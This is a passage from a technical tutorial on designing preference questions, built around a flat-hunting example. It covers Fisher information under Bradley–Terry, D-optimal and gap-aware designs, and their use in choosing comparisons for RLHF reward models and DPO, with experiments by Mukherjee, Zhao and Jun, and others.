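With real choices, the factor $p(1-p)$ returns, and it depends on the utilities the adviser is trying to find. Suppose she knows that each extra 100 euros of rent costs the client one unit of utility, but not what quiet is worth to him. She can ask whether he would pay a given amount more for a quiet flat than for a noisy one. The most informative amount to ask about is the value he puts on quiet, which she doesn't yet know. At that amount he is indifferent, so $p$ is one half. If quiet is worth 200 euros to him, a question at 200 euros has information 0.25, while one at 500 euros has only 0.045, so she would need between five and six times as many answers to learn as much.

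The same tension arose with the standard gamble, where patients' answers were least reliable near the indifference point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an unreliable answer near that point is more informative than a reliable one far from it, provided the errors are random and not caused by, say, the order of the questions.

Many researchers ignore the factor $p(1-p)$ and optimise $V_\pi$ as if the response model were linear. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that such a design is not guaranteed to be optimal. The error can be large, because the linear model favours big differences between options. Doubling a difference vector multiplies $zz^\top$ by four. But if that raises the utility gap from 3 to 6, $p(1-p)$ shrinks by a factor of about 18, so the question with the bigger difference is less informative.

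One remedy is to bound the unknown factor. If the weight vector and every feature vector have length at most 1, no utility gap exceeds 2, so $p(1-p)$ always lies between 0.105 and 0.25. Ignoring this factor then distorts the relative information of two comparisons by a factor of at most 2.4. The assumption is restrictive because it means the client never prefers one flat to another with probability above 0.88. If gaps can reach 5, the distortion can reach a factor of about 38.

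Another is a pilot stage. The adviser asks some of her questions using a design that ignores $p(1-p)$, estimates the weights from the answers, and uses those estimates to calculate $p$ when choosing the remaining questions. This "plug-in" design comes close to the optimum if the pilot estimate is good.

She can also average the information over a prior. If quiet is equally likely to be worth nothing, 200 euros or 400 euros, a question with a 200-euro rent difference gives 0.153 on average, compared with 0.124 for a question with equal rents. The 200-euro difference is reasonable in all three cases but best in only one. In the version that Stanford teaches, the prior also adds its own precision matrix to the total information, so the estimate is well defined even before the questions cover every direction.

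### Designs for ranked lists

The original theorem covers questions that each involve a single vector. Mukherjee and colleagues extended it to lists. They consider $L$ lists of $K$ items each, such as 2,000 questions with five possible answers, and aim to order the items correctly in every list after a person has responded to only some of the lists. The person either scores each item or ranks the whole list.

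They represent list $i$ by a matrix $A_i$. If the person gives scores, its columns are the feature vectors of the items. If the person gives a ranking, its columns are the differences between the feature vectors of every pair, so a list of five has ten columns. The design matrix and the worst-case factor become

$$V_\pi = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \pi(i)\, A_i A_i^\top, \qquad g(\pi) = \max_i \operatorname{tr}\big(A_i^\top V_\pi^{-1} A_i\big).$$

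The trace sums the variance factors of all the columns in a list. The three statements of the original theorem remain equivalent, and the worst-case factor of the best design is still $d$. The proof carries over because the trace is still the rate at which $\log\det V_\pi$ grows when a list receives more weight.

Their algorithm, Dope (short for "D-optimal preference elicitation"), works as follows when people give rankings:

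1. Build the matrix $A_i$ for every list and find the design $\pi$ that maximises $\log\det V_\pi$.
2. In each of $n$ rounds, draw a list at random with the probabilities in $\pi$ and ask a person to rank it.
3. Estimate the weights $\theta$ from all the rankings by maximum likelihood under the Plackett–Luce model.
4. Sort the items in every list, including lists that nobody ranked, by their estimated utilities.

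Plackett–Luce information depends on $\theta$, just as Bradley–Terry information does. Mukherjee and colleagues handle this by replacing the unknown terms with a constant lower bound. The constant doesn't affect which design is best, so they can calculate the whole design before anyone answers.

They proved bounds on two kinds of error. When people give scores, the largest total squared prediction error in any list is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

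$$\frac{d^2 + d\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For the ranking loss $R_n$, which counts the wrongly ordered pairs, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le 2\sum_{\text{pairs}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2 n}{8d}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the utility gap between the two items in a pair. Each pair's chance of being in the wrong order thus falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and close pairs take longest. The guarantee is cautious. With 36 features and a gap of 0.5, it takes about 4,250 rounds to bring the bound for a single pair down to 5%.

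When people give rankings, the prediction bound gains a factor of $K^6$, and the exponent in the ranking bound shrinks by a factor of order $K^4$. If these bounds were tight, longer lists would be much less useful, even though a ranking of five items contains more information than a choice between two. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that an inequality they borrowed may be loose in $K$, and in their simulations the problems became easier as the lists grew longer. They did not prove a matching lower bound, so a better method may exist. They also note that their designs may not be the best for ranking, because the designs target prediction error. The next section covers designs that target the correct order.

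The experiments compared Dope with uniform sampling, two simpler ways of choosing varied lists, and APO, the method from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. APO repeatedly asks about the pair with the most uncertain prediction. The table shows how many rounds the closest competing method or methods took to reach their lowest loss, and how many Dope took to match that loss.

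| Data | Lists × items | Features | Closest rivals | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rankings | 400 × 4 | 36 | 100 rounds | 60 rounds |
| Nectar (answers from language models) | 2,000 × 5 | 100 | 500 rounds | 150 rounds |
| HH-RLHF | 2,000 × 2 | 36 | 1,000 rounds | 300 rounds |

On the Nectar data, the closest rival was APO. On HH-RLHF, uniform sampling was among the closest.

The answers to these queries were all simulated. For Nectar and HH-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the recorded preferences, treated the fitted weights as the truth and generated new answers from them. The response model was therefore exactly right, and the features captured everything that determined the simulated preferences. The savings show what a good design can achieve under those conditions, but real annotators may care about things the features leave out, and their errors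 may follow a different pattern.

Another simulation tested the pilot-stage remedy on choices between two items, with 500 rounds in total. It included an ideal design that no real questioner could use, because it was calculated from the true weights.

| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dope | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Pilot of 400 rounds | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Pilot of 300 rounds | 30.5 | 0.103 |
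| Pilot of 200 rounds | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Pilot of 100 rounds | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| Ideal design | 9.2 | 0.092 |

A short pilot made the predictions much worse, probably because a poor first estimate leads to a poor choice of the remaining questions. Designs with longer pilots ranked the items about as well as Dope did. Even knowing the weights perfectly would have reduced the ranking loss by only 14%, so handling $p(1-p)$ correctly could help only a little in this simulation. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the simpler design was better.

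Dope chooses from an existing set of lists. If the questioner can put any items together, the number of possible lists grows very quickly; forty flats give 658,008 lists of five. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) makes the D-optimal calculation manageable by searching only a random sample of the possible lists at each Frank–Wolfe step.

### Choosing comparisons for training language models

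Language model developers buy many comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use people's choices between answers to fit a reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice as generating several answers to each prompt and picking two at random for people to compare.

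Scheid and colleagues proposed a method, ODPO, that selects the pairs by optimal design instead. It turns each prompt and answer into a feature vector, assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the features, and uses Frank–Wolfe to find a nearly optimal design over all the available pairs. Annotators then receive the whole selection at once, since waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair is impractical. The selected pairs need not contain good answers, because comparing two bad answers does no harm and comparing two excellent answers with almost the same features reveals little about the weights.

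They measure success by simple regret, which is the largest gap in true score, over all prompts, between the best answer and the answer that the fitted reward model scores highest. With $T$ comparisons, ODPO's expected regret is at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. They also prove that every method has a regret of at least a constant times $d/\sqrt{T}$ on some problem. Mukherjee and colleagues lacked a lower bound of this kind, though they measured error differently.

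The two bounds depend on $d$ and $T$ in the same way, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 17,000, so one method could still perform much better than another in practice. The upper bound also requires at least $d^2$ comparisons. That would be about 590,000 for the 768-dimensional features that Mukherjee and colleagues started from, whereas Scheid and colleagues put usual datasets at between 1,000 and 100,000. A developer would have to compress the features first, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, and this may lose some of what people care about.

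Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, applied D-optimal design to a training method that has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model itself, so that it becomes more likely to produce the answers people preferred. The score of an answer is implicit in how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the original model:

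$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_0$. The last term cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt.

Kveton and colleagues treat every layer of the network except the last as fixed, so the difference in scores is linear in the last layer's weights. The information in one comparison is then $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^\top$, where $\phi$ is the difference between the two answers' last-layer features. This is the formula for the client's choice between two flats, multiplied by $\beta^2$.

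Their algorithm, ADPO, keeps the factor $p(1-p)$ and in effect turns the pilot stage into a continuous process. After each answer it refits the weights, recalculates $p$ for every remaining comparison, and asks about the one that would increase the log determinant most. If $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the information collected so far, the increase is

$$\log\big(1 + \beta^2 p(1-p)\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi\big),$$

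so each candidate needs only a short calculation. Choosing one comparison at a time gives a nearly optimal set because returns diminish: a second question in the same direction adds less than the first. A variant, ADPO+, uses answers that people have already given, for developers who have more comparisons than they can afford to train on.

The largest error in the predicted log odds shrinks in proportion to $d/\sqrt{n}$, again ignoring logarithms, if the prompts and answers are varied enough. Kveton and colleagues report good results in simulations that match their assumptions and on real language models. But the proof covers only the linear version, and training a whole network changes the features that the design treats as fixed. *ActiveDPO* drops the linear assumption and uses the language model itself as the reward model when selecting comparisons.

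In ADPO, each question depends on the previous answers, so it loses the main practical advantage of planning ahead, which is that all the questions can be sent out at once. Sending them out in batches is a compromise, and Scheid and colleagues suggest it as a realistic extension of their own method.

### Tests with recorded and machine-made answers

The experiments in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) come closer to real preferences because they use choices that annotators had recorded in HH-RLHF. Each method selected 50 pairs at a time without seeing the choices, and Zhao and Jun then revealed what the annotators had chosen. A fixed language model supplied the features, and Zhao and Jun repeated the experiment 50 times with different training and test sets. Because the choices had already been recorded, the experiments don't show how people respond to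 questions selected for them.

D-optimal selection did well early on and then almost stopped improving. Zhao and Jun note that the D-criterion keeps reducing uncertainty about comparisons even when it is already clear which option people prefer, and this is the more likely reason. They instead attribute the slowdown to the method making no use of people's answers, which doesn't quite fit their formula, because it recalculates $p(1-p)$ from the current estimate.

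Replaying old answers has limits. Each pair in HH-RLHF has only one recorded choice, so the question can't be repeated. The annotators also made their choices without knowing that a method would later select among them. A questionnaire full of close calls might tire people or make them careless, and this wouldn't show up in a replay. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), which ranks language models from pairwise comparisons, has the same limits because it also simulates sequential questions with data that others had already collected.

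In some settings, random selection does as well as a more elaborate method. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with DPO, generating new answers during training. Reward models and larger language models stood in for the annotators. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit score. With the same number of labels, it had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

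Active selection did help in one case. When Oh and colleagues trained the model Gemma-2B to be harmless using random pairs, its average score on standard benchmarks of general ability fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges. With active selection, the score hardly changed.

This result provides little evidence about D-optimal design, because the selection rule is almost the opposite. When a pair has a large difference in implicit score, the model already predicts the choice with confidence, so $p(1-p)$ is small and the answer carries little information unless the pair's features differ a great deal.

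Oh and colleagues' more general explanation is that random selection does well because the model's own answers already form a varied and informative pool. Mukherjee and colleagues also note that uniform sampling is competitive when the features cover the space evenly. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem provides a way to check whether uniform sampling is close to optimal before collecting any answers. In the example with ten pairs of flats, the largest variance factor was 10 under uniform asking, compared with a minimum of 2, so planning could save four fifths of the questions. If five of the pairs had been about quietness and five about rent, uniform asking would have been optimal.

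## Designing questions to get the order right

D- and G-optimal designs are meant to give precise estimates of utility, but an adviser who only needs the right order can often manage with rough ones. Suppose the client's answers so far put the utility gap between the canal and market flats somewhere between 1 and 5, and the gap between the market and station flats between −0.2 and 0.4. The first interval is nearly seven times as wide as the second, but it lies entirely above zero, so the adviser can already rank the canal flat above the market flat. The second interval includes zero, so she can't yet tell whether the client prefers the market flat or the station flat. If she chose her next question by interval width alone, she would ask about the canal and market flats, whose order she already knows.

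### Sorting with error-free answers

Suppose for now that the client never makes a mistake. Forty flats have 40! possible orders, about $8 \times 10^{47}$, and the adviser can't count on any answer ruling out more than half of those that remain. So no method can guarantee the full ranking in fewer than 160 questions, which is $\log_2(40!)$ rounded up. Binary insertion comes close to this limit. The adviser keeps a sorted list and asks the client to compare each new flat with the one in the middle, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until she finds its place. For forty flats this takes at most 177 questions, out of 780 possible pairs. For $n$ flats, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log n$.

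This count treats every order as possible. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) showed that far fewer questions are enough under the ideal-point model, if the adviser knows each option's position in a $d$-dimensional space of features. The boundaries halfway between each pair of options divide the space into cells, and every favourite point within a cell gives the same ranking. The number of cells grows roughly as $n^{2d}$, so the minimum number of questions is of order $d \log n$. If the forty flats differ only in size, 781 rankings are possible, and the adviser can find the right one with ten questions by repeatedly halving the list of midpoints. With two features there are 294,711 rankings, so she needs at least 19 questions.

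Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the $n$ options in random order and compares each new one with those it has already ranked. It skips any comparison whose answer follows from the known positions and the earlier answers. Once it has ranked $k$ options, the cell that contains the favourite point is usually so small that a new boundary crosses it with a probability of order $d/k^2$. The next option has $k$ possible comparisons, so it needs about $d/k$ questions on average, and these add up to order $d \log n$ for the full ranking. In simulations with 100 options and up to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

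The savings depend on choosing each question based on earlier answers. With two features, if the adviser picked pairs at random, they would have to ask at least 552 of the 780 questions to have an even chance of determining the full ranking.

They also depend on strong assumptions. The adviser must know every feature that matters, and the client must rank flats exactly by distance or by a weighted sum of features. The figure of $d \log n$ is an average that treats all the possible rankings as equally likely. With two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the options need at least $n-1$ questions.

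### When some answers are wrong

If repeated answers are independent, as when different people vote, the adviser can ask each question several times and take the majority. Jamieson and Nowak proved that with $R$ answers per question and an error rate of at most $p$, the whole ranking is correct with probability at least

$$1 - 2n\log_2(n)\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(1-2p)^2R\big).$$

For forty flats and an error rate of 10%, 29 answers per question are enough for 95% confidence. With an error rate of 45%, the formula gives about 1,800. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make errors at that rate when two flats differ in utility by 0.2, so a few close pairs can account for most of the answers required.

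A single client may repeat his mistake when asked the same question again, so Jamieson and Nowak get extra votes from questions about other flats. If flat $C$ lies between $A$ and $B$ in the ranking, the client's answers about $A$ and $C$ and about $C$ and $B$ together count as another vote on $A$ and $B$. Flats next to each other in the ranking have no others between them, so the method sets some of them aside and guarantees the order of only the rest.

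They tested this version on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. With the sounds placed in a three-dimensional space, the method used 18.5% of the comparisons and disagreed with the human judgements on 29% of pairs. Even with no limit on questions, distances in that space disagreed with the judgements on 21% of pairs, so most of the disagreement came from errors in the judgements or from the assumption that three dimensions were enough.

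### Dividing uncertainty by the size of the gap

Zhao and Jun turned the opening example into a design criterion for noisy answers. With the same notation as for the earlier designs, but keeping the factor $p(1-p)$, the average information per question is

$$H_\pi = \sum_z \pi(z)\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top,$$

where $p_z = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$. After $n$ questions, the estimated gap for comparison $z$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{z^\top H_\pi^{-1}z/n}$. To settle the order, some multiple $c$ of this error must be smaller than the true gap $|\theta^\top z|$. Rearranging gives the number of questions needed:

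$$n > c^2\,\frac{z^\top H_\pi^{-1}z}{(\theta^\top z)^2}.$$

The comparison with the largest ratio takes longest to settle, so the best design minimises that ratio:

$$\rho^* = \min_\pi \max_z \frac{z^\top H_\pi^{-1}z}{(\theta^\top z)^2}.$$

G-optimality minimises the largest variance without dividing by the gap. In the earlier example, where nine pairs of flats differed only in quietness and one only in rent, it split the questions equally between the two features. Suppose quiet is worth 1 unit of utility to the client and 100 euros of rent is worth 0.5. If the adviser ignores the factor $p(1-p)$ for simplicity, the new criterion gives 20% of the questions to quietness and 80% to rent. The largest ratio falls from 8 to 5, so she needs three eighths fewer questions to get every pair in the right order.

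To calculate this design she would have to know the gaps already. Zhao and Jun's elimination algorithm approximates it in rounds:

1. Ask a set of warm-up questions chosen by G-optimal design, and make a first estimate of the weights.
2. Treat every pair as unsettled, and set a target precision $\varepsilon$ of 1.
3. Use the latest estimate to find the design that best reduces the uncertainty about the unsettled pairs. Ask enough questions to bring the error in each of their estimated gaps below $\varepsilon$. The questions can be about any pairs, including settled ones.
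4. Refit the weights, and settle every pair whose estimated gap is larger than $\varepsilon$. The error is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the sign must be right.
5. Halve $\varepsilon$ and return to step 3 until no unsettled pairs remain.
6. Ask all the questions from these rounds again, and fit the final weights to the new answers.

The last step is needed because the confidence intervals are valid only if the questions don't depend on the answers used for the estimate. Asking everything twice can still take fewer questions than the usual alternative, which is to use an interval that allows for adaptively chosen questions. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, note that the standard interval of this kind is wider by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which multiplies the number of questions by about $d$.

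With high probability, the algorithm orders every pair correctly after a number of questions proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors and some terms that don't depend on how close the pairs are. Zhao and Jun describe this as the first guarantee for active preference learning that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. That is true for the goal of ordering every pair, but an earlier paper by Gu and co-authors already had a bound that depends on the gap for regret, which measures how much worse the chosen answers are than the best ones. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (2021) also has guarantees of this kind for the closely related problem of finding which of many unknown values exceed a threshold.

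The terms that don't depend on the gaps can be very large. For forty flats with twelve features, a 5% chance of error and no utility gap above 2, the formula for the warm-up stage gives more than ten million questions, so no adviser could follow the procedure as written. The guarantee is useful mainly for showing how the number of questions grows as pairs get closer in utility.

### How close the method is to the best possible

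Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound that applies to every reliable method. Consider all the weight vectors that would reverse at least one of the client's true preferences. The questions have to produce enough evidence to rule out each of these, including the one whose predicted answers are hardest to distinguish from the client's. If $T$ is the number of questions this takes under the best design, up to a factor that depends on the permitted chance of error, then

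$$T \ge 8\,\sigma(B)\big(1-\sigma(B)\big)\,\rho^*,$$

where $B$ is the largest utility gap between any two options being compared.

The term in $\rho^*$ is thus within a factor of $1/\big(8\sigma(B)(1-\sigma(B))\big)$ of the lower bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This factor is 1.2 when the largest gap is 2, but 19 when it is 5 and about 2,750 when it is 10. It grows because answers about very unequal options carry little Fisher information. "Nearly optimal" therefore applies only to problems in which no preference is overwhelming, and only to the part of the bound that depends on the gaps.

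### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler method. After each answer, the adviser refits the weights and calculates a confidence interval for every pair. She then asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the interval and $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the estimated gap. This is the amount by which the half-width must shrink before the interval excludes zero. In the opening example, it is $2 - 3 = -1$ for the canal and market flats and $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ for the market and station flats, so she asks about the market and station. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* uses the interval's width alone and would choose the canal and market.

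Suppose ten pairs each depend on a different feature, so an answer about one pair gives no information about the others. Nine pairs have a utility gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. The number of answers needed to settle a pair is inversely proportional to the square of its gap, so the close pair needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. The width rule divides questions almost equally among all ten pairs until the close one is settled, whereas the greedy rule drops each pair as soon as it is settled.

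| Rule | Order of the number of questions | With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest interval width | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 |
| Largest width minus estimated gap | $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ | 110 |

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap. These figures leave out large constants and logarithms. With a 5% chance of error, the condition in Zhao and Jun's proof requires about 57,000 answers on the close pair alone. The ratio of about nine between the two rules is more meaningful than either total.

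The proof covers only this special case. When pairs share features, the greedy rule may also lead to poor questions, because it compares the two items in an unsettled pair directly even if a different comparison would reveal more about that pair. The elimination algorithm avoids this weakness because it can use any comparison to settle a pair.

### Experiments on recorded and simulated choices

Zhao and Jun replayed recorded choices from HH-RLHF to compare the greedy rule with five alternatives: random selection, D-optimal selection, the width rule, selective sampling (which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose interval extends below a threshold) and uncertainty sampling (which picks the smallest estimated gap). The greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than any of them. Uncertainty sampling, unlike D-optimal selection, started slowly but eventually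 came close. This fits the formula, which combines the width that D-optimal selection tries to reduce with the estimated gap that uncertainty sampling uses. In an earlier version of the paper, the greedy rule also did best on the UltraFeedback dataset, but on Nectar uncertainty sampling eventually matched it.

In a further test, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each fitted reward model picked one answer per prompt. Two larger reward models then scored the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives with both scoring models and at three labelling budgets, though some confidence intervals for its advantage included zero. The advantage was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal selection.

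These results support the rule, but they don't show that settling close pairs caused the improvement. If the utility gap is 0.1, annotators choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so a model that orders such a pair correctly will agree with the recorded choice only 5 percentage points more often than one that orders it incorrectly. Ordering close pairs correctly can therefore add little to measured accuracy, and most of the improvement probably came from pairs with larger gaps.

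Zhao and Jun tested a practical version of the elimination algorithm on simulated preferences whose true order they knew. It used only 75 warm-up answers, far fewer than the theory requires. Of the 100 pairs, 60 had gaps between 0.61 and 1, and 40 had gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09. The elimination algorithm settled more pairs than any of the five alternatives, after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. It concentrated on the 40 close pairs, which all depended on the same combination of features, so it gathered little information about the others.

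The test favours the elimination algorithm because Zhao and Jun counted a pair as settled when its estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which is close to what the algorithm is designed to achieve. And 20,000 answers would be enough to ask about every pair 200 times.

### Finding only the best option

A client who will rent only one of forty flats doesn't need to rank them all. If he makes no mistakes, the adviser can find his favourite with 39 questions by asking him to compare each new flat with the best so far, whereas a full ranking takes at least 160 questions.

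For noisy measurements, Soare and colleagues study the linear bandit, a problem in which a learner measures the value of one option at a time and each value is a weighted sum of features plus random error. If $x^*$ is the best option, the ideal design minimises

$$\max_{x \ne x^*} \frac{(x^*-x)^\top V_\pi^{-1}(x^*-x)}{\big(\theta^\top(x^*-x)\big)^2},$$

where $V_\pi$ is the average information per measurement. This has the same form as Zhao and Jun's criterion but includes only comparisons with the best option. A close race between the two worst flats would add many questions to a full ranking and none to this design. Measuring a poor option can still be worthwhile if it reveals a weight that separates the leading candidates.

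The learner doesn't know which option is best, so Soare and colleagues propose reducing the largest variance over the differences between all pairs of options. They call this XY-allocation and the resulting design XY-optimal. Later versions also divide by the gap. The algorithm in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019) matches the lower bound on the number of measurements up to logarithmic factors.

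Zhao and Jun object that finding the best option isn't enough for a reward model, because a model that identifies the best of three answers may still put the other two in the wrong order. This is a good reason to care about the whole order when the reward model will score many answers of varying quality during training. The objection matters much less for the client, who will live only in his first choice.

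### The problem of near-ties

Near-ties greatly increase the number of answers needed for a correct ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap between two flats' scores excludes zero after about 20 answers if the gap is 1, but only after about 1,500 if it is 0.1. If two flats are exactly tied, the elimination algorithm never finishes, so Zhao and Jun assume that there are no exact ties. A design that looks only for the best flat has the same difficulty when the top two are close.

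Yet mistakes matter least for these pairs. If two flats differ in utility by 0.1 and the adviser recommends the worse one, the client loses only 0.1. A method that chooses questions by how much they are likely to improve the decision would rarely ask 1,500 questions to compare two such flats.

The answers may also be misleading. Suppose the client slightly favours whichever flat the adviser mentions first, as if it had 0.2 units of extra utility. If that flat is worse by 0.1, he will still choose it 52.5% of the time, and more answers will only make the adviser more confident in the wrong order. She can deal with this bias by varying which flat she mentions first, but that won't help if her list of features omits something worth 0.2 units to him.

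In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend comparisons with moderate differences in reward and broad coverage of the possible features. In an earlier version, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), they tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, and two classical design methods did best. Fisher information helps explain the preference for moderate differences. If the adviser can scale a difference vector up or down, the most informative question has a utility gap of about 2.4, where the client chooses the better option 92% of the time.

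An adviser can settle some near-ties with fewer questions by asking about a larger difference in the same attribute. Suppose two flats differ only by 10 euros in rent, which is worth 0.1 units to the client. Asking about a difference of 240 euros reveals about 176 times as much about the weight on rent, and under the weighted-sum model the answer also settles the smaller difference. The method doesn't work when a near-tie comes from two large differences that cancel out, such as quiet against a higher rent. The adviser can't scale up that comparison if a flat is either quiet or not.

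For the remaining near-ties, she can set an indifference margin and treat two options as tied when the gap between them is smaller than that margin. Soare and colleagues allow for this in their general definition of the best-option problem, which accepts any option whose value is within a chosen distance of the best. In Zhao and Jun's elimination algorithm, she could get the same effect by stopping early. After a round with target precision $\varepsilon$, every unsettled pair has a true gap of at most $2\varepsilon$, so stopping after the round with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ leaves only pairs with gaps of 0.5 or less unsettled.

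With a margin of 0.5 in the ten-pair example, the greedy rule would need on the order of 14 questions instead of 110, and the width rule on the order of 40 instead of 1,000. The greedy rule's advantage would shrink from a factor of nine to a factor of three. Much of the benefit of designing questions for the correct order therefore depends on how much the adviser cares about very close pairs.

She also needs to know roughly how strong his preferences are to choose the margin. If two flats differ by 0.5 in Bradley–Terry units, the client picks the better one 62% of the time, but this measures how consistently he answers, not how much he would mind a mistake. A margin in euros of rent would be easier for him to judge. With either kind of margin, the result may no longer be a ranking with ties. For example, if the margin is 0.5 and three flats have utilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, each neighbouring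 pair counts as tied, but the client still prefers the best flat to the worst.

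## Choosing the next question from current beliefs

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule chooses each question after seeing the answers so far, but it uses only an estimate and a margin of error. An adviser with a full posterior can also predict the probability of each answer to each question, so she can score each question by how much its answer should help on average. She asks the question with the highest score, updates the posterior by Bayes' rule and repeats. Statisticians call this Bayesian sequential design. How she scores the questions depends on what she wants to use the answers for.

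Suppose three flats, A, B and C, are vacant. She has no idea how her client ranks them, so she treats all six orders as equally likely. She can ask him which of any two he prefers. He answers correctly with probability 0.8 for every pair, and his errors are independent.

### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain she is. If the unknown $u$ has probability $p(u)$, its entropy is

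$$H(u) = -\sum_u p(u)\log_2 p(u),$$

measured in bits. It is zero when she is certain, and $\log_2 6 = 2.585$ bits for six equally likely orders. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed to judge an experiment by how much it reduces entropy on average. For a query $q$ with possible answers $r$, this expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(u) - \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q)\,H(u \mid q, r).$$

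If the client says he prefers A to B, the three orders with A above B each rise to a probability of 0.267, and the other three each fall to 0.067. The entropy falls to 2.307 bits. The opposite answer would leave the same entropy, so the question provides 0.278 bits of information.

There is an easier way to calculate this. The gain is the average of $\log_2\big(p(u \mid q,r)/p(u)\big)$ over all combinations of $u$ and $r$. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals $\Pr(r \mid q,u)/\Pr(r \mid q)$, so

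$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(r \mid q) - \sum_u p(u)\,H(r \mid q, u).$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer as she predicts it now. The second is the average entropy the answer would still have if she knew his preferences. At the start, each answer is equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.722 bits because his answer is wrong one time in five, so the gain is again 0.278 bits. This form is useful because a query has only a few possible answers, whereas the client might have any of infinitely many utility functions.

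With this error rate, each question about a pair can provide at most 0.278 bits on average, so removing all 2.585 bits of uncertainty would take more than nine questions on average. If the client never made a mistake, three questions would always be enough.

In this example the second term is the same for every question, so the adviser could ask the question whose answer she finds hardest to predict. That rule fails when some answers are noisier than others. Suppose two pairs each have a predicted probability of one half under the Bradley–Terry model. For the first pair, she knows the client likes both flats equally, so his answer is a coin toss and the gain is zero. For the second, the utility gap is either 3 or −3, and she doesn't know which. His answer will probably reveal the sign, and the gain is 0.72 bits.

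### Expected value of information

An adviser who only has to recommend one flat can instead score a query by its expected value of information, which is how much it should improve her decision. If $\text{EU}(d)$ is the expected utility of decision $d$ under her current beliefs, and $\text{EU}(d \mid q,r)$ is its expected utility after answer $r$, then

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q)\,\max_d \text{EU}(d \mid q, r) \;-\; \max_d \text{EU}(d).$$

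This is never negative, and it is positive only if some answer would lead her to a different and better decision.

Suppose a recommendation is worth 1 if it is the client's favourite and 0 otherwise. After he says he prefers A to B, the probability of being his favourite is 0.533 for A, 0.333 for C and 0.133 for B, so she would recommend A. The table compares the three questions she could ask next.

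| Next question | Gain about the full order (bits) | Gain about the favourite (bits) | Chance of recommending the favourite afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, again | 0.182 | 0.122 | 0.533 |
| A or C | 0.268 | 0.231 | 0.693 |
| B or C | 0.268 | 0.119 | 0.533 |

If she wants the full order, the last two questions are equally good. If she wants to recommend the favourite, asking about A and C raises her chance of success from 0.533 to 0.693, and asking about B and C doesn't raise it at all. If the client said he preferred C to B, A and C would be equally likely to be his favourite, so she would gain nothing by switching. The middle column measures information only about which flat is the favourite. The question about A and C also scores highest there, though questions that can't change her recommendation can still score above zero.

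The example also shows what she gains by waiting for each answer. If she had to print two questions in advance, her best choice would be to ask about A and B and about A and C. Half the time, the client would say he preferred B to A, and the second question would then be about the wrong pair. Her chance of recommending his favourite would be 0.613, compared with 0.693 if she chooses the second question after hearing the first answer.

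### Adaptive utility elicitation

Chajewska and colleagues used this principle in a program for decisions about prenatal testing. The patient must decide whether to have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormality, both of which carry a risk of miscarriage, and whether to end the pregnancy after seeing the result. At each step, the program calculates the best strategy under its current beliefs, then selects the standard-gamble question with the highest expected value of information. Consecutive questions may therefore concern different outcomes, unlike in a conventional interview.

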